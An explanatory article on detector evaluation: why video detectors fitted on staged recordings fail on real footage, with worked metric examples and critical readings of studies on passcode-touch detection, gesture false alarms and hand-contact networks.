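# Why video detectors tuned on staged recordings fail on real footage

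## How a video detector works and how it is scored

A video detector is a program that reports when a particular event occurs in footage, such as a person falling, someone opening a car door, or smoke rising over a hillside. Some detectors are neural networks trained on thousands of labelled pictures; others are a few hand-written rules about colour and movement. For both kinds, someone has to choose the settings and then check the output against footage for which the correct answers are known. The easiest way to get such footage is to film people acting out the event.

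Many detectors that do well on staged recordings do badly on real footage, either reporting far more events than occur or missing most of them. The causes are partly visual and partly arithmetical, and both are hard to follow without knowing what a detector outputs and how people score it.

### From frames to a report

A detector might use a camera above storeroom shelves to report each time someone lifts a parcel off a shelf. The camera delivers 25 frames a second. In each frame, the detector first proposes candidates, which are places where the event may be happening. A candidate can be a single point or a rectangle (a bounding box), and each one gets a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of how detectors behave on unfamiliar footage, represents the result for one image as a set of triples, each containing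 a box, a class label and a score. The number of triples varies from image to image and need not match the number of real things in view.

The raw output can be very long. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, with two alternative output stages. One produces 8,400 candidates per image and needs non-maximum suppression to remove duplicates, typically by keeping the best-scoring box in each overlapping cluster and dropping the others. The other skips this step and returns at most 300 candidates. A storeroom with one person in it contains at most one lift at a time, so the final result depends heavily on the filters that come next.

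The simplest filter discards every candidate that scores below a threshold. Frigate, an open-source program for security cameras, uses two thresholds. According to the *Filters* page of its documentation, a score below the first counts as zero, and Frigate accepts an object only once the median of its scores over successive frames reaches the second. If the thresholds are 0.6 and 0.85, an object that scores 0.7, 0.55 and 0.85 in its first three frames has scores that count as 0.7, 0 and 0.85. Their median is 0.7, so Frigate does not accept the object yet. The same page warns that too high a minimum loses real objects that are far away or partly hidden (occluded).

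The program can also filter detections by position, keeping only those inside a region of interest, which a person draws by hand or another program finds. In the storeroom, this region would cover the shelves and leave out the doorway. Frigate uses zones this way, for instance to filter out false detections in the sky. It also limits box size to filter out errors such as a leaf labelled as a dog.

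The remaining candidates each cover a single frame, so the program merges neighbouring ones. *Threshold Independent Evaluation of Sound Event Detection Scores* (2022) describes a method for audio, which also applies to video. The program marks every frame whose score exceeds the threshold, then joins each connected run of marked frames into one time span with a start, an end and a label. A single frame below the threshold in the middle of a lift will split it in two unless the program tolerates short gaps. Someone must then choose the gap length, as well as the thresholds and the region.

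### Matching detections to events, and the scores that follow

From here on, an event is one real occurrence of what the detector should find. A detection is one output of the detector, such as a point, box or time span, and may or may not correspond to an event. To score a detector, someone watches the footage, lists the events, and then needs a rule for matching detections to events.

*Interactive Surveillance Event Detection (iSED) Task Overview* (Fiscus and Michel, 2012) describes how NIST, the US standards agency, scored event detection in surveillance video. Each detection consists of a time span, a score and a yes-or-no decision. An algorithm pairs detections with events one to one. A pair counts as a correct detection, an unpaired event as a miss, and an unpaired detection as a false alarm.

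For boxes, the rule also needs a measure of overlap. The standard measure is intersection over union, which is the area the detected box and the true box share, divided by the total area they cover together. *TargetFinder* (2026) defines it in pixels. *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026) sorts the boxes by confidence and matches them one to one with real apples, requiring an overlap of at least 0.5. Under such a rule, a second box on the same apple counts as a false alarm even if it fits well.

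Suppose the storeroom camera records for one hour. People lift 10 parcels, and the detector makes 16 detections, of which 8 match a lift. That leaves 8 false alarms and 2 misses.

| Score | Formula | Storeroom |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | correct detections ÷ all detections | 8 ÷ 16 = 50% |
| Recall (also sensitivity) | correct detections ÷ all events | 8 ÷ 10 = 80% |
| F1 score | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.8 ÷ 1.3 = 62% |
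| False-alarm rate | false alarms ÷ recorded time | 8 per hour |
| Specificity | unflagged non-event windows ÷ all non-event windows | 342 ÷ 350 = 97.7% |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. A detector with perfect recall and 5% precision has an F1 score of 9.5%, whereas an ordinary average would be 52.5%. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is how often the event occurs in the footage.

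Specificity is the odd one out, because it needs a count of non-events. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) puts the difficulty as a question: "how many non-objects are there in an empty image?" The figure in the table comes from cutting the hour into 360 ten-second windows, of which 10 contain a lift and 350 do not, with each false alarm in a window of its own. Five-second windows would give 702 out of 710, or 98.9%, from the same detector on the same hour. Awad, Curtis and colleagues (2023), in *An overview on the evaluated video retrieval tasks at TRECVID 2022*, give this as the reason why a later NIST evaluation, ActEV, divided false alarms by minutes of video: the possible non-events in continuous footage are close to infinite in number. (Some authors use "false alarm rate" for the share of non-event images that a detector flags, which is 1 minus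 specificity and a different quantity.)

Fiscus and Michel give an example of a cost score that combines misses and false alarms in one number. In one hour, a system misses 2 of 4 events and raises 1 false alarm. The score adds the share of events missed, 0.5, to the hourly false-alarm rate divided by 200, for a total of 0.505. A system that outputs nothing gets 1.0. Missing one event in four adds as much to the score as 50 false alarms an hour. This weighting might be reasonable for searching old recordings, but a nurse on a night shift would probably choose a different one.

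### Points, boxes and events are different units

Three detectors may find the same two-second lift equally well but produce different numbers of outputs. At 25 frames per second, the lift fills 50 frames. A detector that puts three points on the lifting hand in every frame produces 150 points, one that draws a box in every frame produces 50 boxes, and one that merges those boxes properly produces a single time span.

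This matters for detection volume, the number of detections per frame or per hour. Anyone can count it without labels. *Empirical Evaluation of Multi-Modal Touch Detection in Over-the-Shoulder Video Surveillance* (Rashidi, 2026) does this with touch points per frame. But when there are more points than real events, the extra points include both duplicates and false detections. Telling them apart requires a rule for merging detections and matching them to real events.

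Scoring by frame can hide missed events. *Automatic Event Detection for Signal-based Surveillance* (2016) gives an example with two events of two frames each. One algorithm finds both frames of the first event and neither frame of the second, while another finds one frame of each. Both algorithms have a recall of 50% by frame, but the first detects only one of the events and the second detects both.

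In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, Sandireddy (2026) ran two small public detectors on 4,306 test images and scored the same saved boxes in two ways. Scored box by box at a threshold of 0.25, one detector had a recall of 72.4% and a precision of 68.5%. Sandireddy then scored each image only on whether it contained any box above the threshold, which is all that an alarm needs. By this measure, the same detector caught 95.7% of the images with fire or smoke and flagged 2.4% of the rest. A slightly misplaced box, or a missed second flame in the same image, lowers the box score but doesn't change the image score.

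The choice of unit can also change how people build detectors. In its 2019 and 2020 rounds, ActEV's main score measured false alarms by their duration. Awad and colleagues report that developers who optimised for this measure built systems that split their detections into many short fragments, and reviewers could not keep up with the output. When the organisers switched to counting false alarms individually, the score penalised fragments, and the systems produced fewer and better detections.

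### Two meanings of "calibrated"

From here on, "calibrated" describes a detector whose settings somebody has fitted to particular recordings, such as the threshold and region for a given camera. Rashidi uses the word this way in the phrase "calibrated staged setting". In statistics, the word describes a detector's scores. Deshmukh and colleagues give the usual definition, which is that scores are calibrated if detections with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time.

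A detector's threshold can be calibrated even when its scores are not. Sandireddy found that, at a threshold of 0.5, one fire detector missed 17.3% of the fire and smoke images and another missed 8.4%, so the same score did not mean the same thing in both. Sandireddy left the scores unchanged and reset each detector's threshold by sorting the scores of held-out images containing fire or smoke and choosing the value that about 5% of those scores fell below. The median threshold was 0.277 for one detector and 0.420 for the other, and both then had average miss rates under 5%.

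Neither kind of calibration necessarily holds when the footage changes. Sandireddy's guarantee assumes that new images resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Deshmukh and colleagues note that a detector's probabilities may also be unreliable on unfamiliar footage, with wrong detections scoring high and right ones scoring low, and that the standard corrections need labelled examples from the same source as the new footage.

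### Staged and uncontrolled footage

Staged footage is video in which people perform the target event on purpose for the recording. Uncontrolled footage is video in which the people testing the detector did not arrange the scene, the camera or the behaviour. Much real test material falls between the two.

Recordings of acted falls are near the staged end of the range. *OmniFall* (Schneider, Marinov and colleagues, 2025) brings together eight public collections of them and describes healthy participants who follow scripts in front of mostly fixed cameras, with safety equipment, and get up straight away. Recordings from a furnished laboratory, where participants do household tasks and make a gesture when prompted, are a little closer to real footage because less of the activity around the acted gesture is staged. The ActEV footage from 2022 is closer still. More than 100 actors carried out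 scripted and unscripted activities at a training site while 29 cameras recorded continuously.

Accident videos are close to the unstaged end of the range, since nobody planned the accident. Schneider and colleagues drew 818 of them from a public collection of mishaps, but they kept clips with a clearly visible fall, so the set lacks long stretches in which nothing happens and falls hidden by furniture such as a sofa. Covering those requires footage like the airport recordings in the 2012 NIST evaluation, which came from five camera views of a busy terminal.

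### Why a test split from the same recordings says little about other places

Developers normally set aside part of their data, tune the detector on the rest, and report its score on the part they set aside. This guards against a detector that has merely memorised its examples, but only if the two parts really differ, and with video they may be nearly identical.

A gesture-recognition system for rescue drones is a clear example of the problem. Its developers collected data from 6 people, tested on 10% of it, and reported 99.09% accuracy. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) gives a likely explanation. If all the frames are shuffled before they are split, a test frame may come from milliseconds before or after a training frame. That the developers did this is inferred, partly because test accuracy was higher than training accuracy. In *Can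 Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave the same explanation and added that the same people, and probably the same sessions, appear in both the training and test sets. If so, the 99% accuracy is very weak evidence that the system would work on someone new.

Official splits can have the same fault. *Rethinking Evaluation for Video Capsule Endoscopy* (2026) found that about 22% of the official test frames in Kvasir-Capsule, a collection of videos from swallowable cameras, came from source videos that also appear in the training set. Splitting by whole video prevents this overlap, but the stricter validation set covered only 6 of the 11 classes because the recordings of the other five, all rare, had to stay in training.

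A loose split between training and test data inflates scores more for some tasks than for others. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) measured this inflation for software that separates the colour of surfaces from the light falling on them, using a quality score in decibels where higher is better. The software scored 17.65 on random frames, 17.28 on later frames of familiar scenes, and 16.16 on entirely new scenes. Holding back the end of each recording for testing removed only about a quarter of the inflation, because the characters, materials and lighting stay the same throughout a scene.

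Even when the training and test sets contain different people, they still share the same room, cameras and script. Schneider and colleagues trained a model on CMDFall, a staged collection with 50 participants, and tested it on participants who were not in the training data. Recall for falls was 91.2% and the F1 score was 93.0%. On the accident videos, the same model had a recall of 51.1% and an F1 score of 52.3%. They also trained a model on UP-Fall, another staged collection. Its recall fell from 57.9% on staged footage to 9.5% on the accident videos, while its specificity barely changed, from 99.8% to 99.6%, which means it had almost stopped reporting falls. F1 may have changed partly because the share of falls differs between the two test sets. Recall does not depend on that share, so it is safer to compare.

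## A touch detector on one staged clip and five public videos

The fall models trained on CMDFall and UP-Fall were tested on people who were not in their training data, but the touch detector that Rashidi described in June 2026 was scored on the same frames it was fitted to. Rashidi fitted it by hand to one staged clip, 120 frames of someone entering a four-key passcode on a phone. The detector then ran on five unlabeled public videos of people using phones.

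Rashidi tested whether someone could use free, ready-made parts and no training to read a typed code from a video of a hand. He concluded that this system could not do it. The study's measurements also went wrong in several ways, and some of its numbers support a different conclusion from the paper's.

### What the four detectors respond to

Four detectors process every frame in parallel, and the system pools their output. Each marks points where a finger might be touching the screen, but none of them measures contact.

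One is MediaPipe Hands, Google's free hand tracker. *MediaPipe Hands* (Zhang, Bazarevsky and colleagues, 2020) describes it as two neural networks. A palm detector draws a box around each hand, and a second network places 21 points, called landmarks, on the hand inside the box. Each landmark has a position in the picture and a depth relative to the wrist. The second network also gives the probability that a hand is present, and whether it is a left or a right hand. Neither network detects touch, and a finger hovering just above the glass produces much the same 21 points as a finger pressing on it. Rashidi lowered the tracker's confidence thresholds from 0.5, the default in Google's *Hand landmarks detection guide*, to 0.3 so that it would pick up hands that were only partly visible.

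The skin filter keeps every pixel whose HSV colour falls within a fixed range: 0 to 20 for hue, 20 to 255 for saturation (how far the colour is from grey) and 70 to 255 for value (how bright it is). The scale is probably the one in *Changing Colorspaces*, a help page for the image-processing library OpenCV, where hue runs from 0 to 179 instead of 0 to 359 degrees. If so, the filter accepts reds and oranges, including quite greyish ones, as long as they are not too dark. A clean-up step then removes specks and fills small holes. The paper does not explain how the remaining patches of skin colour become points.

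The motion detector subtracts each frame from the next and keeps the pixels that changed by more than 30 brightness levels. A finger coming down changes pixels, but so does a finger lifting off, a hand sliding sideways or a digit appearing on the screen.

Finally, the edge detector traces sharp changes in brightness and keeps outlines roughly the size and shape of a finger. The outlines must have an area of 100 to 1,000 pixels and be 1.5 to 6 times as long as they are wide.

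### From points to keypresses

The second half of the system turns points into keys. It merges points that are close together and discards those outside a rectangle that Rashidi placed over the phone by hand. It then expresses each remaining point's position as a fraction of the rectangle's width and height. A grid of four rows and three columns, matching the known keypad, covers the middle of the rectangle. For each point, the system outputs the key whose cell contains it.

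For example, a point halfway across and 62% of the way down falls in the middle column of the third row, so it becomes an 8, whether it marks a fingertip pressing the 8 or the knuckle of a finger pressing the 5. The region and the keypad layout can remove points in the wrong place, but they assign a key to every other point, with or without contact. The paper also doesn't say how the system decides that points in successive frames belong to the same keypress.

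On the staged clip, the detectors produced an average of 13.7 points per frame, or about 1,640 in total, for four keypresses, so many of the points have to be removed.

### Scores on the staged clip

The true sequence was 2, 5, 8, #. In an ablation study, Rashidi scored the full system and then each detector alone.

| Detectors in use | Recall | Precision | F1 score | Sequence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
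| All four | 75.0% | 9.4% | 16.7% | 3.0% |
| Motion only | 75.0% | 10.6% | 18.5% | 3.4% |
| Edges only | 25.0% | 14.3% | 18.2% | 16.7% |
| Skin colour only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| Hand landmarks only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The paper gives no counts, but some can be calculated from its percentages. With four keypresses, a recall of 75% means that the full system found three. A precision of 9.4% then implies about 32 reported keypresses, because 3 ÷ 32 is 9.4%, whereas 31 reports would give 9.7% and 33 would give 9.1%. These counts also match the F1 score in the table, since 2 × 3 ÷ (32 + 4) is 16.7%. So the system probably reported 32 keypresses, of which 3 were correct and 29 were false alarms.

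This reconstruction does not work for every row. The edge detector's scores fit 1 correct report out of 7, but the motion detector's precision of 10.6% falls between 3 out of 28 (10.7%) and 3 out of 29 (10.3%). The paper does not state its matching rule. Perhaps several reports could count as correct for the same keypress, and the true totals might then be larger.

The missing rule also makes the 75% recall hard to interpret, because a system that reports this many keys will get some right by chance. A program that picked 32 keys at random from the 12 on the pad would include any given key at least once 94% of the time, so its average recall would be 94% if the scoring ignored time and order. If the keys had to come up in the right order, it would still get at least the first three about half the time. The recall means more if the scoring also checked when each press happened, but four keypresses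 is still a tiny sample, and an exact 95% confidence interval for 3 correct out of 4 is 19% to 99%.

Rashidi says the landmark model and the skin filter each scored zero on their own mainly because of self-occlusion, where the hand hides parts of itself from the camera. This is plausible for the landmark model, which supplied only 1.3% of the points on this clip. That is about 21 points, the number that one hand yields in one frame, so the model may have found a hand in only 1 of 120 frames. MediaPipe did far better on the first-person lab recording in *Vision-Based Hand Shadowing for Robotic Manipulation via Inverse Kinematics* (2026), finding the hand in 62.8% of 347 frames. There too, it failed mainly when objects or the palm hid the fingers.

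Self-occlusion is a less convincing explanation for the failure of the skin filter, which supplied about 99% of the points on the staged clip but matched no keypress on its own. The hits probably came from the motion detector, since it had the same recall alone as the full system. Adding the other three detectors slightly lowered precision. The combination had a lower F1 score than either motion or edges alone, although detectors are usually combined so that one can catch what another misses.

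Sequence similarity, which the paper does not define, compares the reported string of keys with the true one. The skin filter scored 14.3% with no correct detections, while the full system scored 3.0% with three. The measure probably favours short output, since a string of about 30 keys cannot closely match a string of four.

### Changing the resolution, noise and merging distance

In separate tests, Rashidi then shrank the clip's picture, added random noise to every pixel with a standard deviation (σ) of up to 30, and varied the distance within which two points merge. The full system's recall was 75% in every test.

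| Change | Precision | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 16.7% |
| Picture at 75% size | 8.6% | 15.4% |
| Picture at 50% size | 9.7% | 17.2% |
| Picture at 25% size | 10.2% | 18.0% |
| Noise, σ = 5 | 8.8% | 15.8% |
| Noise, σ = 10 | 8.6% | 15.4% |
| Noise, σ = 20 | 5.7% | 10.7% |
| Noise, σ = 30 | 6.8% | 12.5% |
| Merging distance of 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 pixels | 9.4% | 16.7% |

A flat curve can mean that a detector copes well with poor video. It can also mean that the detector was not using the detail that the test took away, and this is how Rashidi interprets the resolution results. The design of the system supports that reading. Big patches of skin colour and movement survive shrinking. A finger outline with an area of 1,000 pixels, on the other hand, covers only about 63 pixels once its width and height are a quarter of what they were, and the edge detector's minimum is 100. Unless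 Rashidi rescaled that minimum, the edge detector can no longer have been picking out the same fingers, and yet the F1 score went up by 1.3 points. (The paper also concludes that a sharper camera would not help, which goes beyond a test that only made the picture smaller.)

Noise had little effect until σ reached 20, which the motion detector's threshold of 30 may explain. Subtracting one noisy frame from another combines the noise of both, so where nothing moves, the difference has a standard deviation of about 1.4σ. Around 3% of these still pixels would exceed the threshold and count as motion at σ = 10, and around 29% would at σ = 20. Oddly, the score recovered a little at σ = 30, when 48% would, but with one clip and four keypresses, a change this small may be chance.

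Changing the merging distance had no effect on any of the scores, even in the first decimal place. Rashidi attributes this to saturation, meaning that the points are so dense and spread out that merging neighbours never changes which keys the system reports. That could be right, but even shrinking the picture changed the scores a little, and merging points across a dense cloud might be expected to do the same. A programming mistake would also produce five identical results if the setting never reached the part of the program that Rashidi scored. The paper doesn't report the number of points before and after merging, which would help distinguish these explanations.

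### Points per frame on the public videos

The five public videos came from Pexels, a stock-footage site. (The paper describes them as CC0, which waives copyright, but Pexels says everything on the site is under the Pexels licence.) The videos had no labels to score against, so Rashidi counted points per frame.

| Clip | Points per frame (95% interval) | Busiest frame | From the skin filter | From the landmark model |
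|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged passcode entry | 13.7 (13.1–14.3) | 35 | 98.7% | 1.3% |
| Touchscreen dialer | 2.3 (1.3–3.5) | 43 | 38.9% | 61.1% |
| Typing, green screen | 41.3 (38.8–43.9) | 74 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Rotary phone | 56.6 (53.9–59.4) | 108 | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Typing, rear view | 91.3 (89.7–92.9) | 122 | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Typing, blank screen | 158.7 (155.5–161.8) | 205 | 98.2% | 1.8% |

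The detectors produced a median of 57 points per frame across the five public clips. Rashidi did not count the taps in these clips, but assumed that someone typing makes about 0.2 taps per frame. On that assumption, the detectors produced between 11 and 800 times as many points as there were taps. That is far more points than there could have been taps, which limits how high precision could be.

The assumed rate is, if anything, too high. *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (Palin, Feit and colleagues, 2019) reports an average speed of 36.2 words a minute for 37,370 volunteers who copied sentences on their phones as quickly and accurately as they could. Counting five characters as a word, as the paper does, that is about 3 characters a second, or 0.1 taps per frame at 30 frames a second. At that rate, the excess would be twice as large. The rotary phone has no screen, so none of the points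 on that clip can be a screen tap.

The narrow intervals in the table describe only the variation between frames within a clip, and they may be too narrow even for that, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The variation between clips is far larger, with the highest average 69 times the lowest. Five clips are too few to predict the average for a sixth.

### Did the hand-set region apply to the public clips?

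The counts would mean something quite different if the system had already discarded everything outside a rectangle around the phone. Rashidi says the "identical detector" ran on the public videos but doesn't say explicitly whether it included this rectangle. A rectangle that fits the phone in the staged clip would cover an arbitrary part of any other video.

The counts were probably taken before any cropping. Rashidi describes them as the detector's raw output, and the landmark figures support this. On the rear-view clip, the landmark model supplied 46% of the 91.3 points per frame, or 42. Two hands with 21 landmarks each would yield that number if the model found both in practically every frame. Cropping to the phone would almost certainly have removed some of those landmarks, and merging close neighbours would have removed more.

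If so, the counts measure only the first half of the system, whereas the F1 score on the staged clip measures all of it. On the staged clip, the second half reduced about 1,640 points to about 32 reported keypresses, or one for every 51 points. Rashidi did not publish the equivalent figure for the public clips, so the number of keypresses the full system would have reported there is unknown. Part of the excess also comes from counting many points on the same hand.

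### Why skin colour marks the whole hand

Rashidi blames the excess on the skin filter and writes that the system "does not detect taps, it detects skin". This is hard to avoid because of how such filters work.

Jones and Rehg, in *Statistical Color Models with Application to Skin Detection*, built a skin detector from nearly a billion labelled pixels in photographs from the web. It classifies each pixel by colour alone, ignoring its position and the pixels around it. Skin gets its colour mainly from melanin and haemoglobin, which are present all over the hand. A colour range wide enough to include a fingertip will therefore usually include the knuckles and wrist too, whether or not the finger is touching anything.

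This is usually what people want from a skin filter. *Fingertip Detection* (2012) uses one to separate the hand from the background, keeping the largest connected patch of skin colour as the hand. It finds the fingertips in a separate step, after locating the wrist and cropping the picture to the hand.

Many other things are the colour of skin. In the photographs that Jones and Rehg used, 97.2% of the colours that appeared on skin also appeared on something else. Most of those colours were much more common on skin than elsewhere, or the reverse, so the classifier still worked fairly well. It detected about 80% of skin pixels and wrongly accepted 8.5% of the rest. Wood and copper-coloured metal caused the most errors, producing dense patches of false detections. A wooden desk under a phone could also produce them.

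Fixed colour ranges like Rashidi's tend to be less precise than this kind of statistical model. *Color Invariant Skin Segmentation* (Xu, Sarkar and Abbott, 2022) compared several methods on 2,000 test photographs. For two methods based on fixed ranges, 57% and 63% of the pixels marked as skin were skin, compared with 78% for a statistical classifier and about 90% or more for neural networks. The fixed ranges also did worst on the darkest skin, where one had an F1 score of 47%, compared with about 68% to 70% on the other five skin tones. Rashidi does not report the skin tones of the people in the clips, though they could affect the counts.

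However, these scores all measure skin detection. A perfect skin detector would mark every visible part of the hand in every frame, but it would not record touches any better.

The skin filter clearly explains the results on the blank-screen and rotary clips, where it supplied nearly all the points, but it doesn't explain all five. On the green-screen clip it produced about 9 points per frame, fewer than the 13.5 on the staged clip, and the landmark model produced the other 33. The landmark model also supplied most of the points on the dialer clip and nearly half on the rear-view clip.

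Rashidi suggests that a coloured background suppresses the skin filter on the green-screen and dialer clips. That is doubtful, because a filter that applies fixed limits to each pixel separately classifies a hand the same way in front of green as in front of white. The green could matter if it reflected onto the skin or upset the camera's colour balance, but the paper doesn't test this. Rashidi also says that points from the motion and edge detectors feed the same stream and can't be separated, so the points counted as skin or landmarks may include some from those detectors.

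### Comparing the staged clip with the public ones

The system's F1 score on the staged clip was only 16.7%, so it had already failed on the one clip to which Rashidi had fitted its region. Rashidi concludes that this score "collapses on uncontrolled footage", but there is no F1 score for that footage.

The counts also do not separate staged from uncontrolled footage very well. The staged clip has 4 keypresses in 120 frames, or 0.033 per frame, so its 13.7 points per frame are about 410 times the true rate. At the assumed rate of 0.2 taps per frame, the ratio is lower on three of the five public clips: about 11 on the dialer clip, 210 on the green-screen clip and 280 on the rotary clip. The dialer clip, which shows someone using a touchscreen, is probably the closest of the five to passcode entry, and it has the fewest points of all, about a sixth as many per frame as the staged clip.

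Other differences between the clips could account for much of the variation. The staged clip is a first-person view and the public ones are third-person. A hand close to the camera fills more of the picture and may well produce more skin-coloured points than a distant one, but the paper doesn't report how large the hands appear or the resolution of the videos. The public clips came from a stock library. Rashidi did not arrange them, but a video producer presumably set up the green-screen shot with some care, and it is a poor substitute for ordinary security footage.

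Rashidi acknowledges the main limitation, that only one clip has known keypresses, and says the scores describe this system on this clip, not its accuracy in general. A script rechecks every number in the paper against the saved results. This guards against copying errors but would not catch a lenient matching rule or a setting that had no effect, and the study had no co-author to check for either. The study also tests no detector trained on touch itself, such as the one in *Detecting Precise Hand Touch Moments in Egocentric Video* (2026), whose labels mark the moment a hand makes contact with an object. The poor results therefore apply only to this set of ready-made filters and do not show how a trained touch detector would have done on the same six clips.

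## When the detector responds to hands and gestures instead of the event

The skin filter in Rashidi's system marks a hand whether or not it is touching anything. The filter relies on a proxy cue, a visible feature that usually accompanies an event and that a detector responds to instead of the event. Some proxy cues come from hand-written rules like this filter. Neural networks can also learn them in training, because a network learns whatever separates examples with the event from examples without it. In staged recordings, the easiest difference to learn may be a raised arm or an object in someone's hand.

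Suppose the owner of the storeroom films 50 clips of an actor lifting a parcel off a shelf and 50 clips of people walking past. The actor raises an arm in 49 of the lifts, and one of the passers-by raises an arm too. A program that reports every raised arm then runs in the same storeroom for a week, during which people lift 50 parcels and raise their arms 2,401 times for other reasons, such as checking a label, stretching or waving to a colleague.

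| | Staged clips | Ordinary week |
|---|---|---|
| Lifts | 50 | 50 |
| Lifts with a raised arm | 49 | 49 |
| Raised arms without a lift | 1 | 2,401 |
| P(cue given event) | 49 ÷ 50 = 98% | 49 ÷ 50 = 98% |
| P(event given cue) | 49 ÷ 50 = 98% | 49 ÷ 2,450 = 2% |

The program's recall is P(cue given event), the share of events in which the cue appears, and its precision is P(event given cue), the share of the cue's appearances that come with an event. Recall is the same in both columns, but precision falls from 98% to 2% because the staged clips contain hardly any raised arms without a lift. Test clips from the same shoot would also contain hardly any, so the program would pass.

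### Ordinary movement in a living room

Freeman, Jota and colleagues (2015), in *A Dataset of Naturally Occurring, Whole-Body Background Activity to Reduce Gesture Conflicts*, measured how often ordinary movement sets off a gesture recogniser. One of their examples was the Nest Protect, a smoke alarm that people could silence with a wave, or accidentally with normal arm movements.

The researchers furnished a laboratory as a living room, with a sofa, armchairs, snacks and a games console, and invited 13 groups of four people, almost all of whom knew one another. Each group spent an hour there doing as they liked, which gave 52 person-hours of recordings. To encourage reaching and passing, the researchers supplied only one game controller and put the snacks where two of the four people couldn't easily reach them.

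Depth cameras estimated the positions of people's joints, and the recogniser checked for four gestures: a swipe, a wave, a point and an AirTap, which is a short push of the palm towards the television. In seven of the groups, a small screen prompted someone to perform one of these gestures about every three minutes, 140 times in total.

The recogniser was trained on gestures that six seated volunteers performed on request. It chose the right gesture in 99% of the examples from the same volunteers that were held back from training. That test assumed that someone was always making a gesture. Accuracy fell to 83% when "no gesture" was added as an option.

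In the living room, the cameras tracked the person well for only 62 of the 140 prompted gestures, and the recogniser detected 48% of these, or about 30. Tracking often failed when people crossed their legs, leaned on each other or held things, and there were no joint positions at all for 41 of the prompts. The gestures also became subtler and more individual as the hour went on.

Over the same recordings, the recogniser produced 73,729 false alarms. Even if it had detected all 140 prompted gestures, its precision would have been only 0.2%. (The researchers chose the number of prompts, so a different schedule would give a different precision.)

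The paper reports one false alarm every 5.1 seconds per participant, which does not match its count of 73,729. Over 52 hours, that count works out to one every 2.5 seconds, or about 1,400 per person-hour. A rate of one every 5.1 seconds would require about 104 hours of recordings. The researchers may have counted each person's two arms separately, which would double the hours, but the paper doesn't explain the figure. It also doesn't describe a rule for merging repeated detections of the same movement, so there may have been fewer than 73,729 distinct movements.

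Freeman and colleagues then looked at 20 false alarms for each gesture. Poor tracking had caused many of them. Among the rest, they found five common causes:

- reaching for an object or handling it, which resembled a swipe or a point
- talking with the hands, which could resemble any of the four
- touching oneself, for example to scratch, which often resembled a wave
- changing position, such as leaning back with the arms forward on an armrest, which resembled a point
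- stretching, which resembled an AirTap or a point.

They did not count how many false alarms each cause produced, but the list explains why the 99% score was so misleading. The volunteers came to perform gestures, and nobody recorded them scratching or reaching for crisps.

### Changing the gesture or adding counterexamples

One remedy is to choose a gesture that people rarely make by accident. Freeman and colleagues designed a replacement gesture for each of the four and ran the same type of recogniser on the same recordings.

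| Original gesture | False alarms | Replacement | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swipe | 38,005 | Short pause, then a swipe | 2,494 |
| Point | 19,120 | Large circle with the arm extended | 5,409 |
| Wave | 15,716 | Continuous circling with the forearm raised | 5,172 |
| AirTap | 888 | Push forward, then flick upwards | 268 |
| Total | 73,729 | | 13,343 |

The total fell by a factor of 5.5, mostly because of a pause added before the swipe. But 13,343 false alarms is still one every 14 seconds per person. The researchers could not measure recall for the new gestures, because the on-screen prompts had never included them. The recogniser was trained on only 10 examples of each, compared with about 80 for each version of the old gestures, and it might have produced fewer false alarms partly because it was worse at recognising the gestures. The researchers also designed and tested the gestures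 on the same recordings, which probably makes the result look better than it is.

This remedy is only available when the designer can choose the event. Nobody can ask people to fall over in a more distinctive way.

Another option is to train the detector on examples of the cue without the event. *HaGRIDv2* (Nuzhdin, Nagaev and colleagues, 2024) added such examples to a collection of hand-gesture photographs. In the first version, the "no gesture" examples all showed a relaxed hand hanging down, so a detector could do well by treating almost any other hand as a gesture. The new version also included hands near the face, holding a cup or moving in conversation, and false alarms fell to a sixth of their previous level.

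The test photographs showed different people from the training photographs, so the improvement is more than memorisation. However, both sets came from the same collection, whose contributors photographed themselves on request. The result therefore shows that counterexamples help with the kinds of movement someone thought to include, and the living-room list suggests that some are easy to leave out.

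### Learning to detect contact

A touch detector needs counterexamples in which the hand is close to the object but not yet touching it. First-person video has many of these, since each touch follows many frames of a hand approaching. *Detecting Precise Hand Touch Moments in Egocentric Video* describes HiCE, a network that has to pick out the frame in which contact begins.

Contact is often hidden between the finger and the object, so the annotators inferred it from a change in how the hand moved, or from the object moving or changing shape, and marked the first frame of contact. They labelled 8,456 touches in 4,021 clips with some help from software, which labelled most of the training clips from one of the two sources. On clips with manual labels, the software was off by an average of 1.94 frames. The test labels were all manual.

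HiCE crops and enlarges each hand, then combines details from the crop with features of the whole frame. It compares frames over time and gives each one a touch score and an estimate of how many frames away the touch is. During training, the target score is highest at the labelled frame and declines on either side, so the network learns to distinguish the touch from the moments around it.

*Hand-Object Contact Transition Detection in Egocentric Video* (Nguyen, Dong and colleagues, November 2026) extended this work with a network called OASIS, which also finds the moment of release. A release is hard to detect from the hand alone because the hand often stays near the object after letting go, so OASIS also learns to locate the object. Without that part, its average score over both tasks fell from 51.2 to 40.9.

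These scores are average precision, which is the precision averaged over all levels of recall as the threshold changes. A score of 100 would mean finding every touch with no false alarms. After the removal of duplicate detections, HiCE scored 71.0 and OASIS scored 71.4 for touches when a detection could be up to two frames early or late. With one frame of tolerance, the scores were 46.1 and 51.4. When the detection had to fall on the exact frame, they were only 6.5 and 8.4. (Removing duplicates can shift or merge the best detections. Without that step, both networks scored between 16 and 17 on exact frames.)

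A program that only detected hands would score far below the networks' two-frame scores, because hands stay in view much longer than the few frames around each touch. So these networks have learned something much more specific to contact. The low exact-frame scores are less worrying than they look, since a one-frame error matters little for most purposes and the labels may be off by a frame.

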